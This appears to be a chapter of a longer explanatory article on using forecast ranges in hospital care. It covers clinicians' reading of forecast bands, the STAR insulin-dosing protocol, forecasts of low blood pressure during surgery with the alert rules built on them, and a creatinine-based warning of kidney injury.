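Rollwagen and colleagues tested forecast bands on 12 ward managers or assistant managers and 4 nurses at a hospital. The forecasts were of staffing needs and absences, not vital signs, and the bands were 95% intervals. Participants had to identify the days with the highest or lowest values and those with the most or least uncertainty. An information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The score combines how many of the chosen days were correct with how many of the correct days participants found, and 1 is perfect:

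| | No band | Band | Band and past performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that needed action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Lowest uncertainty in care demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Highest uncertainty in absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Participants identified the days that needed action almost perfectly with every display, but most struggled to say where the forecast was most or least certain. The band also reduced their confidence, which may be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain. Showing past forecasts beside the real outcomes had mixed effects on understanding. Confidence partly recovered, but that could be due to chance. With only 16 participants, the study can identify problems with a display but can't estimate how common they are among hospital staff.

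Staff opinions are more favorable. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 42 nurses about intervals around the predicted probability of an infection and reported that the nurses found the output valuable for decisions. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a doctor asked for "confidence intervals, not just a score". But Joslyn and Savelli cite a study of climate charts in which how well people thought they understood a chart was largely unrelated to how well they did. Before introducing P10 to P90 ranges, a hospital should therefore test whether staff read them correctly, as well as asking whether they like them.

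### What to display with a range

Readers need to know what the range predicts and how well such ranges have performed. For the forecast of 62 to 82, a panel beside the chart might contain:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Forecast | One MAP reading at 2 pm: a 10% chance of 62 or lower and a 10% chance of more than 82 |
| Local hit rates for MAP two hours ahead | P10: 9%; P50: 51%; P90: 88% |
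| Test population | 412 adults in this unit, including 130 on vasopressors |
| Test period | January to June 2026, after the last recalibration |
| Treatment assumption | Staff continue to adjust vasopressors as they did during the test period |

The hit rates must be for the measurement and horizon on the screen, because good results for MAP at two hours don't show that creatinine forecasts at 24 hours are reliable. A description of the test population shows whether it included patients like the one in the bed, and separate hit rates for patients on vasopressors would be more useful still. If the software uses a planned treatment sequence, as DRIFT does, the panel should display that plan. When staff depart from the plan, they should no longer rely on the range.

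## Acting on the edges of an interval: insulin doses and blood-pressure alerts

The median is often the wrong number to base a decision on. Suppose a pharmacist must assume one creatinine value to set tomorrow's dose of a drug that the kidneys remove. If the true value is higher than assumed, the drug builds up and may harm the patient, which usually matters more than the smaller-than-necessary dose that results if the true value is lower.

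If each 0.1 mg/dL of underestimation costs nine times as much as each 0.1 mg/dL of overestimation, the average cost is proportional to the pinball loss for P90. P90 is therefore the best single value to plan on. In general, the best value is the quantile at level

cost of underestimating ÷ (cost of underestimating + cost of overestimating),

where both costs are per unit of error. A ratio of nine to one gives 0.9, equal costs give 0.5, and a ratio of one to nine gives 0.1. With normally distributed errors and a nine-to-one ratio, planning on P90 instead of P50 cuts the average cost by 56%. If errors in both directions cost the same, it raises the average cost by 72%.

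Other decisions depend on whether a value crosses a limit. Suppose that preparing a vasopressor infusion at noon takes 1 unit of effort and would avert harm worth 10 units if MAP is 65 or lower at 2 pm. The preparation is worthwhile if the chance of such a reading is more than 10%. That is true whenever P10 is below 65, so the forecast with a P10 of 62 justifies it. If the infusion would avert only half of the harm, the chance has to be more than 20%. The three quantiles show only that the chance is between 10% and 50%, so they aren't enough to decide that case.

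Both calculations assume that the quantile is calibrated. If only 84% of outcomes fall at or below P90, planning on it is appropriate when an underestimate is about five times as harmful as an overestimate (84 to 16), instead of nine times.

### How STAR chooses an insulin dose

Insulin dosing is the clearest example in intensive care of a decision based on the edge of an interval. Critical illness often raises blood glucose, and staff lower it with insulin. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia (low blood glucose), which can damage the brain. Christchurch Hospital in New Zealand uses the STAR (Stochastic TARgeted) protocol to dose insulin as part of its standard care. STAR uses a 90% interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

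Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues (2019), in *3D kernel-density stochastic model for more personalized glycaemic control*, describe how it works:

1. The software estimates the patient's insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly a given amount of insulin lowers their glucose, from recent glucose readings, insulin doses and feeding.
2. It forecasts the 5th to 95th percentile range of that sensitivity over the next one to three hours.
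3. For each permitted combination of insulin and feeding, it converts the sensitivity range into a range for future glucose.
4. It looks for a combination that places the glucose range within the target band of 4.4 to 8.0 mmol/L (80 to 145 mg/dL) and keeps the 5th percentile at or above 4.4.

Glucose falls further when sensitivity is high, so the 95th percentile of sensitivity gives the 5th percentile of glucose. As a simplified example, suppose a patient's glucose would be 8.0 mmol/L in an hour without insulin. Each unit of insulin will lower it by an amount with a 5th percentile of 0.3, a median of 0.6 and a 95th percentile of 1.0 mmol/L. The forecasts for three doses are:

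| Insulin dose (units) | 5th percentile of glucose | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

All three medians are well within the target band, but 4 units would leave more than a 5% chance of glucose below 4.4. The largest acceptable dose, in steps of half a unit, is 3.5 units. If the sensitivity range were narrower, from 0.4 to 0.8 with the same median, the patient could receive 4.5 units at the same risk.

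By the earlier formula, planning on a 5th percentile makes sense when a value that is too low does 19 times as much harm as one that is too high by the same amount. STAR's designers, however, treat the limit as a safety rule that each hospital can set for itself, and did not derive it from a comparison of harms.

Other rules restrict the dose further. *Tight glycemic control can be achieved in adult ICU patients safely* (Seret, Uyttendaele and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a version in which the hourly injection cannot exceed 6 units or rise by more than 2 units at a time. Feeding can vary between 30% and 100% of the patient's goal. Nurses enter the data on a tablet at the bedside, choose whether to measure again in one, two or three hours, and can override the suggested dose. The software does not offer the longer intervals if no treatment would be safe for that long.

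*Pilot proof of concept clinical trials of Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control* (Evans, Shaw and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial with seven patients in which STAR used the median forecast, rather than an edge of the interval, when glucose was above 7.5 mmol/L. The aim at those levels was to lower glucose to 85% of its current value. A large fall was less dangerous from there, and planning on the 5th percentile mattered more once glucose was near the target.

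### Why STAR forecasts sensitivity instead of glucose

As with vasopressors and blood pressure, hospital records don't show what a patient's glucose would have been after a different insulin dose. STAR deals with this problem by separating the patient's response from the treatment. Its main equation for the rate of change of glucose is

dG/dt = −pG − S × GQ/(1 + aQ) + (P + E − C)/V.

Here G is blood glucose, S is insulin sensitivity and Q is the concentration of insulin in the fluid around the cells. The first term is the glucose the body removes without insulin, at rate p. The second is the glucose it removes with the help of insulin, and the constant a limits the effect of high insulin levels. In the last term, P is the glucose from feeding, E is the liver's production, C is the brain's consumption and V is the volume through which glucose spreads. Two more equations describe how injected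 insulin enters the blood and reaches the cells.

The software finds the value of S that makes the equations reproduce the patient's recent glucose readings. To compare 3 units of insulin with 4, it keeps the same forecast range for S and changes only the insulin. Under the equations, more insulin always lowers the forecast glucose. A network trained only on hospital records might instead predict that more insulin raises glucose, because patients with high glucose get more insulin.

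The comparison is valid only if the equations are right and S doesn't depend on the dose. In practice, S also reflects whatever the equations leave out. Thomas, Pretty and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing the impact of insulin sensitivity variability on glycaemic outcomes*, note that these omissions include sensor noise and changes in the liver's glucose production. Uyttendaele and colleagues cite a later finding that forecasts based on sensitivity alone tended to underestimate changes in sensitivity when glucose was low. The range may therefore be less reliable near the lower limit, where an error is most dangerous.

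### A narrower range and a slightly larger dose

The original forecasting model, called 2D, predicts the next hour's insulin sensitivity from its current value alone, so it gives the same range to every patient with that value, whether it has been steady or has just doubled. The newer 3D model also uses the previous hour's value. Both use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over each past case and adds the curves together. The software then forecasts from the part of the resulting surface that matches the patient's recent values.

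Uyttendaele and colleagues compared the models on 681 treatment episodes, using four-fifths of the patients to build each model and the rest to test it, in rotation. The results for the 90% ranges were:

| | One hour | Two hours | Three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 2D | 91.4% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Coverage, 3D | 90.5% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Share of forecasts in which 3D was narrower | 73.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
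| Median reduction in width in those forecasts | 24.4% | 17.9% | 15.5% |

The 3D model gave narrower ranges than the 2D model for most forecasts, and its coverage was slightly closer to 90%. Its ranges were typically narrower when sensitivity had changed by less than 20% in the past hour and wider after larger changes. They were wider in 26% of one-hour forecasts, by a median of 22%. The improvement came from distinguishing stable patients from unstable ones, which the 2D model could not do.

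The team also argued that the 3D model was safer because its ranges were more often wider than the 2D ranges when the next value fell outside them. That comparison groups forecasts by their outcome, which causes the problems described earlier. Coverage calculated separately for small and large changes in sensitivity would be better evidence.

For dosing, the 95th percentile of insulin sensitivity matters much more than the width of the range, because it determines the lowest plausible glucose. The 3D model lowered this percentile by a median of only about 6%. STAR changes insulin in steps of half a unit per hour, so a difference that small often leaves the dose unchanged. An evaluator of STAR would therefore need to know how often sensitivity exceeds the 95th percentile, as well as the coverage of the range.

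The team then simulated treatment with each model. Each simulated patient was a real patient's hourly sensitivity record, from which the equations calculated the glucose that would have followed different doses. With the 3D version, the median insulin dose was 3.0 units per hour and glucose was between 4.4 and 6.5 mmol/L for 61% of the time, compared with 2.5 units and 56% with the 2D version. With both versions, glucose was below 4.4 for 2% of the time, and 11 of the 681 simulated patients had severe hypoglycemia (glucose below 2.2). The narrower ranges permitted somewhat more insulin without a measurable increase in low values.

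### When sensitivity varies more than expected

A range based on all hours of all stays can be too narrow for the most variable hours. Thomas and colleagues found that median insulin sensitivity rose by 42% from the first six hours of treatment to the next six, then by 28%, and then by 1%. The spread of hour-to-hour changes shrank over the same period. They therefore built a separate model for the first 18 hours in intensive care, with noticeably wider ranges.

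In simulated trials, 5.5% of glucose values during those hours were below 4.4 mmol/L with the general model, compared with 4.4% with the separate one. The protocol is meant to allow 5%, so only the separate model stayed within the limit. Median glucose rose only from 6.3 to 6.5 mmol/L, and the time within the target band was almost unchanged. But the team tested the separate model on the same 287 patients whose data they used to build it, so the benefit for new patients may be smaller.

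A similar problem appeared in clinical use. In the first trial at the University Hospital of Liège in Belgium, patients who had just had heart surgery varied more than the model predicted. According to *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*, the team then built a model from heart surgery patients and other patients' early days in intensive care. Both cases are failures of conditional coverage, and in both, a range that is too narrow leads directly to too much insulin.

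Measuring less often also makes the range wider. In *Risk and reward*, Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues (2020) simulated measurement intervals of up to six hours instead of three. Measurements fell from 12 to 8 a day. The protocol's doses were more cautious, and median glucose rose from 6.5 to 6.9 mmol/L, yet the number of simulated patients with severe hypoglycemia rose from 14 to 19 out of 681. A sudden rise in insulin sensitivity can fall outside even a wide range, and it takes longer to detect when measurements are further apart.

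The same study tested a version that also kept the 95th percentile of glucose at or below 8.5 mmol/L. Keeping both edges within limits leaves fewer acceptable treatments. With six-hour intervals, this version kept glucose in the target band 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the standard version, but mainly by feeding patients less. The median patient received 60% of the feeding goal instead of 90%.

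### STAR's results in patients

Most of the clinical evidence comes from treatment records without a randomized comparison. In the seven-patient pilot, 4.2% of readings were below 4.0 mmol/L, just under the 5% limit. *Translating A Risk-Based Glycaemic Control Framework for Critically Ill Patients* (Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues, 2020) compared 10 patients in Liège on the full STAR protocol with the records of 20 earlier patients on the hospital's usual one. Glucose was between 4.4 and 8.0 mmol/L 88% of the time with STAR and 55% with the usual protocol, which aimed for a slightly higher band. In both groups, 1% of values were below 4.4 mmol/L, but STAR required 12 measurements a day instead of 7.

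Christchurch Hospital began using the 3D model in April 2019. In *STAR-3D Clinical Trial Results*, Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues reported no severe hypoglycemia in the first 567 patients. The 2026 study by Seret and colleagues extends to December 2024 and covers 1,085 patients, with 1,430 treatment episodes. The table sets its results beside the simulated trial of the 3D model:

| | Simulated | Clinical, 2019–2024 |
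|---|---|---|
| Time at 4.4 to 8.0 mmol/L | 88% | 71% |
| Time below 4.4 mmol/L | 2% | 0.9% |
| Episodes with severe hypoglycemia | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Median insulin (units per hour) | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Measurements per day | 12.9 | 14.9 |

The columns show why simulated results can't replace clinical ones. They can't be used to judge the simulations' accuracy, because the simulations involved different patients and assumed that staff followed every recommendation. Severe hypoglycemia occurred in only three clinical episodes. In two, the patient was receiving no insulin at the time, and the third followed a sudden, extreme rise in insulin sensitivity.

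A low-glucose rate of 0.9% is well below the 5% limit, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts were calibrated. The limit applies to each decision, and many patients had a risk much lower than 5% because their glucose was far above 4.4 mmol/L or they had reached the maximum dose. To test calibration, an evaluator would count how many glucose readings fell below their own forecast 5th percentile.

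The rate may also miss some low values. The team estimated hourly glucose by drawing straight lines between measurements, so a dip between two normal readings would not appear. They excluded 27% of episodes, including those shorter than ten hours. The study had no comparison group and did not examine deaths or complications.

### Forecasting the burden of low blood pressure

Insulin dosing has an established protocol built around a forecast range, but the evidence for blood-pressure alerts is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, Zhao, of GE Healthcare, tested whether forecasts of low pressure during surgery could trigger useful warnings. Zhao used VitalDB to forecast how far mean arterial pressure (MAP) would fall below 65 mmHg and for how long.

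The target, called burden, adds up the shortfall below 65 over the next 15 minutes:

burden = Σ max(65 − MAP, 0) × time.

Ten minutes at 60 mmHg gives a burden of 50 mmHg·min, and one minute at 45 mmHg gives 20 mmHg·min. The study calculated the shortfall every ten seconds before averaging, so a brief dip still counted.

Burden can't be calculated from the median pressure forecast. Suppose MAP at each moment is normally distributed with a median of 71 mmHg and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. The median is above 65 mmHg, so it has no shortfall, but the average shortfall is about 1 mmHg because some possible pressures are below 65. Over 15 minutes, the expected burden is about 16 mmHg·min. As with the time below 65 mmHg, the P90 of burden can't be calculated from separate pressure quantiles. Zhao therefore trained boosted trees to forecast the quantiles of burden directly.

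The data came from 3,304 patients with an arterial line, split by patient. The test group had 506 patients and 15,575 forecasts, about a third of which were followed by some low pressure. The table gives the pinball loss for the P90 of burden, where lower is better, and the share of outcomes at or below it:

| Forecasting method | P90 loss | Share at or below P90 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2.900 | 90.7% |
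| Trees, last MAP only | 2.538 | 90.9% |
| Trees correcting persistence | 2.256 | 91.2% |
| Trees forecasting burden directly | 2.196 | 91.2% |
| Direct trees with six more inputs | 2.193 | 91.3% |

Persistence assumes that the last pressure will continue for 15 minutes, then adds a quantile of this assumption's errors in the training data. The study's main comparison, fixed in advance, was between persistence and the trees that correct it. The trees lowered the loss by 0.644 mmHg·min, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 0.487 to 0.814. Forecasting burden directly was slightly better still. The six extra inputs, which included the burden so far, helped on the validation patients but made no clear difference on the test patients.

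All five methods had a hit rate close to 91%. The trees had a lower loss because they better separated the patients heading for low pressure from the others.

The hit rates are for the whole surgical group, not for unstable patients or patients in intensive care.

### Why better quantiles did not settle the choice of alert

An alert needs a rule that turns a forecast into a signal. Zhao compared three rules, each applied to the P90 of burden every five minutes:

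- **Threshold:** the alert starts when P90 exceeds a set value and stops when it no longer does.
- **Two forecasts:** P90 must exceed the value in two forecasts in a row.
- **Hysteresis:** the alert starts above the set value but stops only when P90 falls below half of it, which prevents rapid switching on and off.

The set value for each rule was the one that caught the most episodes on the validation patients with at most 0.25 false alerts an hour. An episode was at least two consecutive minutes below 65 mmHg. An alert counted as a success only if it started 1 to 15 minutes before an episode that followed at least five minutes of normal pressure. Each alert could count for only one episode; otherwise, an alert that never stopped would appear to catch them all.

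There were 589 such episodes in the test data. The results were:

| Forecast and rule | Episodes caught | Alerts that caught one | False alerts per hour | All alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, threshold | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Direct trees, threshold | 13.4% | 9.7% | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Direct trees, two forecasts | 16.3% | 14.3% | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Direct trees, hysteresis | 13.8% | 11.7% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
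| Six more inputs, threshold | 10.9% | 8.2% | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Six more inputs, two forecasts | 16.3% | 14.0% | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Six more inputs, hysteresis | 13.1% | 11.0% | 0.20 | 0.46 |

False alerts are those that matched no episode. Most of the other alerts came after an episode had begun or repeated an earlier warning. The problem is clearest with persistence, which gives every patient with a MAP of 65 or more the same forecast and so cannot pick out those whose pressure is about to fall. Its P90 was well calibrated overall but almost useless as an early warning.

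The trees' better forecasts improved on this, but even the best combinations missed five episodes in six. For the trees with more inputs, the two-forecast rule caught 96 episodes, with a median warning time of six minutes. Zhao concludes that the results don't support a claim of clinically reliable early warning.

Among the better models, a lower loss also did not mean better alerts. The trees with six more inputs had a slightly lower loss than the trees without them, yet caught fewer episodes under the threshold and hysteresis rules. One reason is that the loss averages over every forecast, including many made during stable pressure or during an episode, while an early warning depends only on the forecasts shortly before an episode starts. The loss also measures errors in mmHg·min, while the alert test counts a brief, shallow episode as much as a long, deep one.

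Choosing a rule also means weighing the episodes it catches against the alerts it produces. For the trees with more inputs, changing from the threshold rule to the two-forecast rule raised the number of episodes caught from 64 to 96. The alert rates imply about 1,500 hours of monitoring, and over that time the change added about 120 false alerts, or nearly four for each extra episode caught. The total number of alerts still fell by about 100, because there were fewer late and repeated ones. Staff who want fewer alarms of any kind would therefore prefer the two-forecast rule, while those who mind only false alarms would have to decide whether catching one more episode justifies nearly four more false alerts.

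The P90 loss penalizes underestimating burden nine times as heavily as overestimating it, but that ratio doesn't answer that question, because choosing an alert rule means weighing the harm of a missed episode against that of an unnecessary interruption. Zhao did not assign values to these harms, so the study's results describe the trade-off without showing which point on it is best. An evaluator should compare alert rules directly, either at the same rate of false alarms or with stated weights for the two harms.

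### The width of a range as a warning sign

Software can also use the distance between the edges as an input to another prediction. Xu and colleagues tried this with OmniTFT's creatinine forecasts in a retrospective analysis of 4,685 eICU stays. For patients who had not yet developed kidney injury 24 hours after admission, they predicted whether moderate to severe injury would occur in the next 24 hours. They defined this as creatinine at least doubling from its lowest earlier value, which happened in only 45 stays.

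One set of models predicted the injury from all creatinine results so far. Another also used summaries of OmniTFT's creatinine forecast for the next day. Adding the forecast raised the score from 0.693 to 0.763, on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.022 to 0.127. If staff had reviewed the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, they would have found 33 of the 45 cases with the forecast and 26 without it.

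The forecast summary with the largest positive weight was the span of the range, calculated as the highest P90 minus the lowest P10 over the 24 hours. The span differs from the width at any one time. If the range is always 0.2 mg/dL wide but its center rises from 1.0 to 2.0 mg/dL during the day, the span is 1.2 mg/dL. A large span can therefore mean that creatinine is expected to rise or fall, that the forecast is uncertain, or both.

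A wide span can be a useful warning even if the range is miscalibrated. If every P10 were 0.1 mg/dL too high and every P90 0.1 mg/dL too low, every span would be 0.2 mg/dL too small, but ranking patients by span would give the same order. The span's success as a predictor therefore does not show that the range covers 80% of outcomes. A protocol like STAR, in contrast, depends on the position of the edge itself.

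The analysis has several other limits:

- With 45 events, many results were uncertain. Average precision, which summarizes how many flagged patients have the outcome, rose from 0.088 to 0.127, but the interval for the gain included zero.
- The comparison models used only creatinine, while OmniTFT's forecast draws on many other measurements. The gain may come from this extra information, which a model could use without forecasting creatinine at all.
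- The team selected the best model separately for each set of inputs, so the comparison is between two complete procedures and doesn't isolate the effect of the forecast.
- Patients needed a creatinine test in the following 24 hours to be included, which favors those whom clinicians chose to test.

Reviewing 30% of patients would mean about 1,400 reviews to find the 33 cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what staff could do for the patients they found, which the analysis did not examine.

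### Evidence of patient benefit

None of these studies shows that acting on a forecast range reduces deaths or complications. For glucose, any benefit also depends on whether tighter control helps patients. *Glucose Management in the ICU* (2026) reports that an early trial at one hospital suggested tighter control improved survival, but the international NICE-SUGAR trial, with 6,104 patients, found higher mortality at 90 days. Guidelines therefore generally recommend starting insulin only above 10 mmol/L. *HbA1c-based personalization of glucose management in critical illness* (2026) notes that experts still disagree about whether targets should differ between patients.

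STAR's developers attribute the harm in earlier trials to protocols that caused too much hypoglycemia. A Belgian trial has since tested tight control with better tools. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it assigned more than 9,000 patients to a blood-glucose target of either 4.4–6.1 or 10–11.9 mmol/L, with a computer algorithm guiding the insulin doses. The trial's report, *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (2023), gives 90-day mortality as 10.5% with tight control and 10.1% with the higher target, a difference that chance could explain. Patients in both groups needed intensive care for a similar time, but severe kidney injury and one kind of liver problem appeared less common with tight control.

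The trial did not test STAR, whose target band is wider, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from STAR. But it does mean that keeping glucose in a lower range is not, by itself, evidence of better survival. The most favorable result STAR's developers cite is from SPRINT, an earlier Christchurch protocol, with which mortality fell by 25% to 40% among patients who stayed at least three days. SPRINT used fixed tables without a forecast range, and the hospital introduced it as a change in practice, not in a randomized trial.

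For blood pressure, Zhao cites two trials in surgical patients in which strategies to avoid low pressure did not reduce cardiovascular complications. Another trial, INPRESS, found less organ dysfunction when staff kept pressure close to each patient's usual level. These trials tested treatment targets, not forecasts, and Zhao's alerts have never guided treatment. A direct test would randomly assign patients to the same treatment protocol with or without the forecast range and compare deaths, organ injury and the harms of extra treatment.
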